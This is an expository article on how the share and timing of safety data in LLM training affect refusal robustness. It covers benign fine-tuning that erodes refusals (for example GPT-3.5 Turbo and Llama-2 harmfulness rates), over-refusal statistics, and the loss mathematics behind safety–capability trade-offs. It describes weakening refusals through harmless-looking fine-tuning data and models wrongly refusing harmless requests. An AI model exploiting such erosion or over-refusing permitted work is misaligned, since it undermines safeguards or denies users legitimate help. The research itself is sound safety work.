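# How the proportion and placement of safety data shape safety robustness after fine-tuning

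## How safety behaviour is trained, measured and lost

Before releasing a large language model, a developer trains it on *safety data*, which consists of examples meant to produce safe behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples cost money to write and check, and too many can make the model less useful, so the developer has to decide how many to use and when in training to use them. The developer also has to consider what happens after release, because other people may train the model further for their own purposes, and that training can weaken its refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

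A developer chooses both the safety share and the placement of safety data. The *safety share* is the fraction of a training mixture that is safety data, counted in examples unless tokens are stated. *Placement* is when the safety data appears in training.

### The stages of training

Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because Meta documented its training at length and other researchers later used it to show how refusals weaken. Its training began with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that this text contained 2 trillion tokens. Meta did not filter it aggressively for toxic content, partly so that the model could later learn tasks such as detecting hate speech.

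A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions or decline them. It acquires both habits in the *alignment stage*, the post-training in which a developer teaches it to follow instructions and behave safely. This stage usually opens with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is training on requests paired with model answers. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i),$$

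where $x_i$ is a request, $a_i$ is the answer in the training set and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If $a_i$ is a refusal, each update makes that refusal more probable after that request. Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 examples, some for helpfulness and some for safety. One of the safety examples pairs a request for a brutal, swearing "roast" with a polite refusal. After a few thousand safety demonstrations the team switched to human preferences for the rest of the safety training, having noticed that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than those of the average annotator.

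In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers instead of writing them. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers and marked the better one, and the company collected 1,418,091 such comparisons. From these the team trained reward models, which take a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and output a score $r(x,y)$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the basic loss is

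$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of three points for the chosen answer brings it down to 0.05. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict: detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them.

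*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but needs no separate reward model. It replaces $r(x,y)$ in the ranking loss with the scaled logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model now assigns to the answer, divided by the probability that a frozen earlier copy assigns to it. Training raises this quantity for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In a safety pair, the chosen answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. The Allen Institute for AI made many of the pairs for its open model family *Olmo 3* (2025) by having a large model write the chosen answer and a very small model write the rejected one.

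*Later fine-tuning* is the further training of an already aligned model on a new task after its release, often by someone other than its developer. For example, a company might train a chat model on its customer-service transcripts. Many users do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights frozen. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes how LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. This saves computation and memory, but training so few parameters can still change a model's behaviour a good deal.

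The share of safety data can differ between a model's training stages. For Olmo 3 Instruct, three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in the SFT mixture (5.1%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts in the DPO mixture (10.3%). For the reinforcement learning that follows, the developers list general chat, mathematics and code, but no separate safety category.

The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. Suppose that 5 examples in 100 are refusals of 100 tokens each and the other 95 are answers of 500 tokens each. The safety share is then 5% by examples but about 1% by answer tokens. Some examples labelled as safety data also don't contrast good behaviour with bad. Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe preferred answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

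The placement of safety data can vary independently of its proportion. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) puts safety material into mid-training, a phase between pretraining and the alignment stage, and then applies one of three SFT mixtures of 10,000 examples each: all safety prompts, about half safety and half general prompts, or no safety prompts. The mixture without safety prompts tests whether the earlier safety training survives when later training doesn't reinforce it.

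### Measuring safety and its price

Researchers usually measure safety by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. A lower ASR means a safer model. Despite the name, many test sets consist of plainly worded harmful questions, with no attempt to trick the model. Because a test can produce thousands of answers, researchers normally have another language model judge them.

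A useless model can score better than a useful one if ASR is the only measure. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses all 200, so its ASR is 0%. Model B fulfils 4 of the harmful requests and refuses 6 of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 4%. Model A has the better ASR, even though it refuses every harmless request. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) make the same point about safety benchmarks in general in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

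The missing number is the *over-refusal rate*, the percentage of harmless test requests that a model refuses. It is 100% for model A and 6% for model B. Models tend to over-refuse requests that look harmful but aren't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures over-refusal with the XSTest benchmark, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

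The measured rate of wrongful refusals depends largely on which harmless requests are tested. Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in their ordinary helpfulness tests. It refused far more often on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate rose on both sets as they mixed in more safety data.

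Real models can come close to model A. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on harmful prompts alone, reached an ASR of 2–3% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. It also refused 32–36% of plain harmless requests and 74–84% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in adversarial wording to the training data cut refusals of plain harmless requests to 14–17% but raised ASR to 5–8%. Choosing between the two models by ASR alone would therefore favour the first, even though it refused about a third of plain harmless requests.

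A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without producing harmful content, for example by replying with a warning and general information, or with nonsense. A judge that checks for refusals will count either reply as a failure, while one that checks for harmful content may count neither. ASR figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same test requests and judge.

*Capability cost* is the loss of general ability or helpfulness that safety training causes. Researchers also call it the alignment tax or safety tax, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If $J(\theta_0)$ is a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks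 before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its average score afterwards, the tax is

$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

A model that improves on those tasks pays no tax.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed line of reasoning and a flat refusal. The share of harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the model from which s1.1-32B was trained. With 1,000 safety examples that contained long chains of reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the share of harmful answers was still 30.8%. Both runs used the same number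 of examples, so the proportion of safety data alone cannot explain the difference in lost accuracy.

An average score can also hide which abilities decline. In trials on the earlier OLMo 2, the Olmo 3 developers added safety data to a base SFT mixture, and the mean over eight benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0. A coding test accounted for more than half of the loss, falling from 23.2 to 14.0, while a general knowledge test rose from 50.0 to 51.7. Based on results like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that usefulness must fall.

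### Robust against what

"Robust" has at least three meanings in work on refusals, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Robustness to harmful prompts is how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including jailbreaks, while its weights stay fixed. The attack success rate (ASR) on the released model measures this directly.

Robustness to harmful fine-tuning is a model's ability to keep its refusals when someone fine-tunes it on data chosen to remove them. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen uploaded data for harmful content, although screening misses some of it. A publisher of downloadable weights cannot screen the data that others use for fine-tuning.

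The main subject here is robustness to *benign fine-tuning*, which is later fine-tuning on data that contains no harmful content and has no harmful purpose. *Safety erosion* is the loss of safe behaviour during later fine-tuning. Screening benign data does little to prevent erosion, since there is nothing harmful to find. The person doing the training may also never notice the erosion, because a firm that tunes a model to summarise invoices, for example, will test it on invoices. The boundary with harmful fine-tuning is not always clear, because someone with bad intentions could choose harmless-looking data to weaken refusals.

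### The benign fine-tuning experiments of 2023

This line of work started with a finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the aligned models Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two common sets of everyday instructions and answers, to represent a well-meaning user's data. They also connected the Llama model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images.

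The researchers trained each model for one pass through its dataset. For Llama, they followed Meta's official recipe, updating all the weights with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so careless settings cannot explain the results.

For the safety test, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer against the policy, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The *harmfulness rate* is the percentage of answers that scored 5, which makes it a strict form of ASR because a partly harmful answer that scores 4 does not count. For each dataset, they used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) before and after training, so a change of prompt cannot explain the difference either. The harmfulness rate before training varies slightly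 between datasets because their system prompts differ.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate rose in all five cases. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave 1 fully harmful answer in 330 before fine-tuning on Alpaca and 53 after it. Its average score rose from 1.05 to 1.79 on the five-point scale, so most of its answers were still harmless or close to it. In the same paper, fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data raised the rate by up to 90 percentage points, compared with at most 26 for benign data.

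When models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally eroded safety more, while more epochs did not necessarily increase the damage. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, in both models and with every benign dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered some categories better than others, or that the imbalance may come from pretraining. If the safety data is the cause, its distribution across subjects matters as well as its total share.

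They suggested that the erosion might occur because the model forgets its earlier training or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists later proposed explanations, including alignment that affects only the first few words of an answer and similarity between the safety data and the new data.

### How well the finding has held up

Later studies found the same effect in newer models and in other kinds of model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that fine-tuning on as few as 100 benign examples can raise ASR to high levels while reducing general usefulness only mildly. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. In Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* experiments, training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning problems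 to produce s1.1-32B raised the harmful share of its answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, before any safety data was added.

The size of the effect is much harder to establish than its existence. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on equal-sized portions of Alpaca and Dolly with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random elements of training. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. Yet after four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A nine-point gap between two safety mixtures, each tested once, could therefore be due to chance.

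Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness fell below the starting level. They infer that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. If so, we can learn little from this result about how the underlying model responds to benign data.

In a larger re-test, Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied LoRA to four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on five benign datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were, on average, about as safe as before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started from a poor 27%, ended up safer after training on most of the tasks, and only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average. It is unclear why safety recovered. Users tend to keep the checkpoint that performs best on their task,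 which in these experiments was usually the last one, so measuring after one epoch can overstate how much safety a deployed model loses.

Some of the apparent erosion in that re-test was measurement error. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 6.8% harmful answers to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. When the researchers read the outputs of models trained on such restricted formats, they found that many replies to harmful questions were incoherent, often a single letter. The safety classifier Llama Guard had marked many of these as unsafe. The models had lost the ability to answer open questions, which the scores counted as a loss of safety. The researchers recommend always measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

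Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful can depend on the test questions. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions, but more harmful than before on a selection of clearly harmful prompts from another collection, BeaverTails. To find out whether a larger share of safety data or an earlier placement protects a model, a developer will need to repeat the runs, test with more than one set of harmful requests and read the answers.

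## A data mixture as a weighted sum of objectives

Changing the proportion of safety data changes the loss that training minimises. A short calculation gives the exact effect, which helps explain why a few per cent of safety data can change a model substantially and why later training can undo that change.

### From safety share to penalty weight

Suppose a developer draws each training example from the safety data with probability $p$ and from all the other data, here called the task data, with probability $1-p$. Let $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ and $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ be the average losses on the two kinds of data for a model with weights $\theta$. The expected loss on the next example is

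$$L_p(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

so each update follows, on average, the gradient of this weighted sum. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, rely on the same identity in their translation experiments. They set the weight of each language pair simply by changing how often it appears in a batch.

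Dividing the sum by $1-p$ doesn't move its minimum, and it leaves

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *penalty weight* on the safety loss. A safety share of 1% gives a penalty weight of 0.01, a share of 10% gives 0.11, and a share of 50% gives 1.

The identity holds on average over many batches, but single batches can depart from it. If safety data makes up 3% of the mixture and each batch has 16 examples, about 61% of batches contain no safety examples. With 128 examples per batch, that falls to about 2%.

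Researchers often state the goal as a constraint instead. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) minimizes task loss among models whose safety loss is at most a small amount $\epsilon$ above that of the starting model. This constraint sets the level of safety before training, whereas a data share sets only how much task loss the developer will accept to reduce safety loss. Choosing $p = 0.1$, for example, means accepting up to 0.11 units of extra task loss for each unit of safety loss removed, and the developer learns the resulting level of safety only after training.

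### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter $x$, a task loss of $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and a safety loss of $10x^2$. The task loss is lowest at $x=1$ and the safety loss at $x=0$. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

$$(1-p)(x-1) + 20px = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1-p}{1+19p}.$$

| Safety share $p$ | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best $x$ | Task loss | Safety loss |
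|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

A 3% share of safety data reduces the safety loss by 62% and adds only 0.07 to the task loss. Raising the share from 10% to 50% reduces the safety loss by less than one unit and nearly doubles the task loss.

A small share of safety data removes most of the safety loss here because that loss is steep. Its second derivative is 20, against 1 for the task loss, so a small move away from $x=1$ lowers the safety loss a lot and raises the task loss only a little. If the safety loss were $\tfrac12x^2$, as flat as the task loss, the best $x$ would be $1-p$, and a 10% share would remove 19% of the safety loss instead of 90%.

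*DataRx* (2026) reports some evidence that refusals in a language model behave like the steep loss rather than the flat one. The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, mixing in varying proportions of safety data. A small number of examples from Aegis, a safety dataset, was enough to cut ASR significantly. Lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal.

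In some of those runs, however, adding still more Aegis data raised ASR again. The weighted sum alone cannot produce this. Let $\theta_1$ be the best model for a penalty weight $\lambda_1$, and $\theta_2$ the best model for a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each has the lowest weighted sum for its own weight, so

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta_1) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_1) \le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_2) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_2),$$
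$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta_2) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_2) \le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_1) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_1).$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\big(L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_2) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_1)\big) \le 0$. So at the true minimum, a larger share never increases the loss on the safety data, whatever the shape of the losses. It can still increase ASR on requests that the safety data doesn't cover. *DataRx* suggests that this may have happened because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them. Training that stops short of the minimum could also be responsible.

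### Counting examples or tokens

The same safety share can produce different penalty weights, depending on how the training software averages the loss. Suppose 10% of the examples are refusals of 50 tokens and the rest are answers of 450 tokens, so refusals make up 1.2% of the tokens. The penalty weight on the refusals' per-token loss is 1/9 if the software averages within each example first, but 1/81 if it averages over all tokens. Refusals would have to be half of the examples to make up 10% of the tokens.

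NVIDIA used two ways of averaging when it trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of conversations, where conversation $c$ has $n_c$ answer tokens and token $t$ has loss $\ell_t$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t}\ell_t}{\sum_{c} n_c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{samp}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t}\ell_t.$$

The token average $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}$ gives refusals a weight of 1.2% in the example above, and the per-conversation average $\mathcal{L}_{\text{samp}}$ gives them the full 10%. NVIDIA's developers found that a single stage of supervised fine-tuning made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. They therefore trained first with the token average and then with the per-conversation average, which restored that ability. A token average reduces the influence of any short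 answer, including a short refusal, although the developers were not concerned with refusals here.

According to *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), averaging by conversation has the drawback of encouraging brevity, while averaging by token lets long samples dominate. That model's developers had samples whose lengths differed by a factor of up to 100, and they compromised by scaling each sample by the inverse square root of the number of tokens the model has to predict. This rule would give the refusals above a weight of about 3.6%.

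Software errors can also change the weight. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a bug in the training frameworks OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory and in early versions of verl. The frameworks average the loss within each small batch and then average those averages, so a small batch with few answer tokens counts as much as one with many. In the example above, refusals would get a weight of 10% with one training example per small batch, but 1.2% with all the examples in one batch. Two teams that both report "10% safety data" could therefore have trained with safety weights that differ by a factor of about eight. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, addressed a related problem by summing token losses instead of averaging them.

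### The Pareto front and what fixed weights miss

One model *dominates* another if neither of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that no other model dominates. For a model on the front, neither safety nor capability can improve without the other getting worse. In the worked example, every $x$ from 0 to 1 is on the front.

Training on a mixture with a constant safety share is a form of *linear scalarization*, which means minimising a fixed weighted sum of losses. If both weights are positive, the minimum lies on the front, because a model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. Xin and colleagues state a partial converse: if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, every point on the front minimises the sum for some choice of weights. The worked example is convex, so raising $p$ from 0 to 1 moves the minimum through every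 point on its front.

Because the losses of neural networks are not convex, fixed weights can miss parts of the Pareto front. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple case in which the task loss is $\cos x$ and the safety loss is $\sin x$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The possible pairs of losses form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and none of them dominates another. If the developer can accept a safety loss of at most 0.6, the best achievable task loss is 0.8. The weighted sum at that point is $0.8 + 0.6\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the safety loss. The sum is 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. The compromise has a lower sum than the first endpoint only if $\lambda$ is below 1/3, and a lower sum than the second only if $\lambda$ is above 2, so no fixed weight makes it the minimum.

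In this example, training produces a model optimized only for the task when the safety share is below 50%, and only for safety when it is above 50%. A developer who tried a range of shares would see a sudden jump between the two and never find the compromise.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit as a constraint and adjusting the penalty weight during training. In the simplest version, each step changes the weight by

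$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{safe}} - \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable safety loss and $\eta$ a step size. For a data mixture, this would mean sampling more safety data while the safety loss is above the limit and less once it is below. On the quarter circle, their method found the compromise at every limit they tested, although it needed a damped version of the update. It can also save training runs. In a separate experiment, where the requirement was that half of a network's parameters be zero, a search over fixed weights took seven full runs to meet the requirement. The researchers acknowledge that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and still violate it on new data.

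It is unclear how often such gaps occur in the fronts of real language models. *Panacea* (2024) proves that there are none if a model can represent every possible distribution over answers. Blending the answer distributions of two such models gives a third possible model whose expected rewards lie on the straight line between theirs, which fills in any gap. The proof does not cover real networks, because their weights constrain their answers to many requests at once.

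### Specialised optimizers and well-chosen weights

*Task interference* occurs when updates that improve one training objective worsen another. Researchers in multitask learning have designed many optimizers to reduce it. Most compute a separate gradient for each task and rebalance the gradients at every step. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. If these methods reliably beat the best fixed weights, tuning the share of safety data would be a poor substitute.

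Xin and colleagues tested five such optimizers on models that translate English into French and a second language. They trained 54 models per language pair, combining nine sampling rates with six learning rates, to trace the front for fixed weights. With Chinese or German as the second language, every specialised optimizer landed on the front that the fixed weights had traced. With Romanian, which had only 610,320 training examples compared with 40.9 million for French, a fixed sampling ratio of about 30 to 70 gave better test results for both languages than any specialised optimizer. Making the network deeper improved the whole front.

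They also found that careless tuning can make an optimizer look better than it is. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) adds the task losses with equal weights instead of tuning them, and uses ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping. On three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks, no specialised optimizer consistently did better. On a benchmark with 40 facial attributes, PCGrad, one of those optimizers, took about 35 times as long per pass through the data as the equally weighted sum. Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialised optimizers had looked good in earlier work partly because they reduce overfitting, which can also be done with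 less computation.

Equal weights do worse on harder problems. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) trained one network to predict 11 properties of molecules and compared it with separate networks for each property. The single network was on average 135.7% worse with equal loss weights and 53.62% worse with the best specialised optimizer, Nash-MTL. They then retrained it using fixed loss weights, set to the values Nash-MTL had settled on. The result was nearly the same, 53.66% worse, so the optimizer's advantage came from finding good weights. Fixed weights gave less stable results, however. With a set taken from a run with a different learning rate, the network was between about 50% and 95% worse.

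The main theoretical case against fixed weights comes from Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They studied a two-layer linear network in which all tasks share the first layer. If this layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, any positive weights let the network do its best on every task at once. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity, and the Pareto front can include trade-offs that no fixed weights reach. In a test on three torque-prediction tasks for a robot, with a single shared unit, they trained models with 100,000 random weightings. Nearly all the models favoured one or two tasks. Two versions of a specialised optimizer found balanced solutions that the weightings had missed.

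This result has limited bearing on a simple safety mixture. In the case with one shared unit, fixed weights reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can leave no two of them negatively correlated. With two tasks, flipping at most one sign always achieves this. The failure therefore needs at least three objectives, such as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that look harmful, and solving mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues also assume that all tasks have the same inputs, but safety and task data have different inputs.

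None of these comparisons involved refusals, but they suggest that a developer should try several safety shares, tuning the learning rate for each, before turning to a more complicated optimizer. This takes many training runs, and *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good weights with little compute as a major open challenge.

### When the safety share falls to zero

Benign fine-tuning without any safety data sets $p$ to 0. In the worked example, the minimum is then $x=1$ and the safety loss there is 10, whatever share the developer used before. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 closes a tenth of the remaining distance to $x=1$ at every step:

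| Earlier safety share | Safety loss at the start | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.96 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 4.5 | 9.90 |

After 10 steps, the model with the larger earlier share of safety data is still much safer, but by 50 steps the difference has almost vanished. In this example, the earlier share affects how long safety lasts but not where training ends up.

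The earlier share or placement of safety data therefore has a lasting effect only if later training stops before it converges or some parameters matter for safety but not for the new task. To illustrate the second case, add a parameter $y$ that starts at 0, and let the safety loss be $10x^2 + 5(y-1)^2$ while the task loss stays the same. Training to convergence with any positive safety share moves $y$ to 1. The task loss has no gradient in $y$, so later training on the task alone leaves $y$ at 1, and the safety loss ends at 10 instead of 15. Large networks can have many directions like $y$. They can also have several separate minima, and the starting point may determine which one training reaches.

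The example is too simple to fully capture fine-tuning. Once the safety data is gone, the example's safety loss only rises, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness often rose and then fell.

Experiments on small language models show that dropping earlier data hurts accuracy. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) compared nine schedules for training two models, each roughly the size of GPT-2, on several tasks. Schedules that trained the tasks together had about ten times the accuracy on the worst task of schedules that finished one task before starting the next. Among the joint schedules, summing the gradients, alternating between tasks and using a variant of PCGrad gave results within a couple of percentage points of each other.

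The order of training can also matter while the scarce data is still in the mixture. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, trained a translation model on English to French for 400,000 steps and then on a mixture of French and Romanian for 50,000. The model translated into Romanian better than any model trained on a fixed mixture throughout, even though it had seen fewer Romanian tokens. When a small dataset is in the mixture from the start, it repeats so often that the model overfits to it. Adding it only in a short final phase avoids this and allows it a larger share of the mixture. The method did not help with French and Chinese, where both datasets were large. Training only on Romanian in the second phase made the model forget French.

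Safety datasets are usually small compared with the rest of the training data, so the same effect could occur with them. The weighted sum doesn't account for this effect because it describes the model's loss on the training data, not its performance on new requests.

### Upper bounds on the loss of safety and capability

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted sum to fine-tuning after alignment. In the paper's setting, someone fine-tunes an aligned model on a new task and wants to keep it safe but lacks the developer's original safety data, so they mix in substitute safety data with penalty weight $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues derive separate upper bounds on the losses of safety and capability.

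The *safety gap* $G_s$ is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss on that data. Write $L_{\text{orig}}$ and $L_{\text{sub}}$ for the losses on the original and substitute data, and mark the lowest possible values with a star. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$G_s = \big[L_{\text{orig}}(\theta) - L_{\text{sub}}(\theta)\big] + \big[L_{\text{sub}}(\theta) - L_{\text{sub}}^*\big] + \big[L_{\text{sub}}^* - L_{\text{orig}}^*\big].$$

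The middle part depends on the penalty weight. Let $m$ be a model that reproduces the substitute safety answers perfectly. Since the trained model $\theta$ minimises the weighted sum, its sum is no larger than that of $m$:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{sub}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda L_{\text{sub}}^*,$$

and rearranging gives

$$L_{\text{sub}}(\theta) - L_{\text{sub}}^* \le \frac{L_{\text{task}}(m) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta)}{\lambda} \le \frac{2C}{\lambda},$$

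where $C$ is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. The first and last parts are small if the substitute data resembles the original in both its requests and its answers. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the middle part but cannot make up for unsuitable substitute data.

The *capability gap* $G_f$ is the corresponding excess loss on the new task. To bound it, Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with a hybrid that gives the task answer to every input found in the task data and the safety answer to every other input. The hybrid has the lowest possible task loss, and it loses safety only on inputs that occur in both datasets. The same argument as before then gives

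$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in the substitute safety data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the safety answers $\hat\mu(x)$ differ from the task answers $\mu_f(x)$. Chen and colleagues call the shared inputs *context overlap*. The bound rises with more overlap, stronger disagreement or a larger penalty weight. It is zero for every $\lambda$ when there is no overlap.

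Both bounds depend on strong assumptions. The proofs assume a limit on how negative a log-probability can be, and this limit is large for long answers. For example, a 450-token answer has a log-probability of −312 if each token has a probability of 50%. The capability bound also assumes that a single model can behave exactly like the hybrid. Finally, the formula counts inputs as overlapping only if they are identical. A request for help with a crime is never identical to an algebra problem, so for most real datasets the formula predicts almost no loss of capability.

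Experiments have still found a trade-off between safety and general ability. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 4,000 safety examples mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. Larger safety shares made the models safer but reduced their general ability more. Limited capacity, unfinished training, or refusals that spread to similar harmless requests could each explain this trade-off, and the theorem's assumptions exclude all three.

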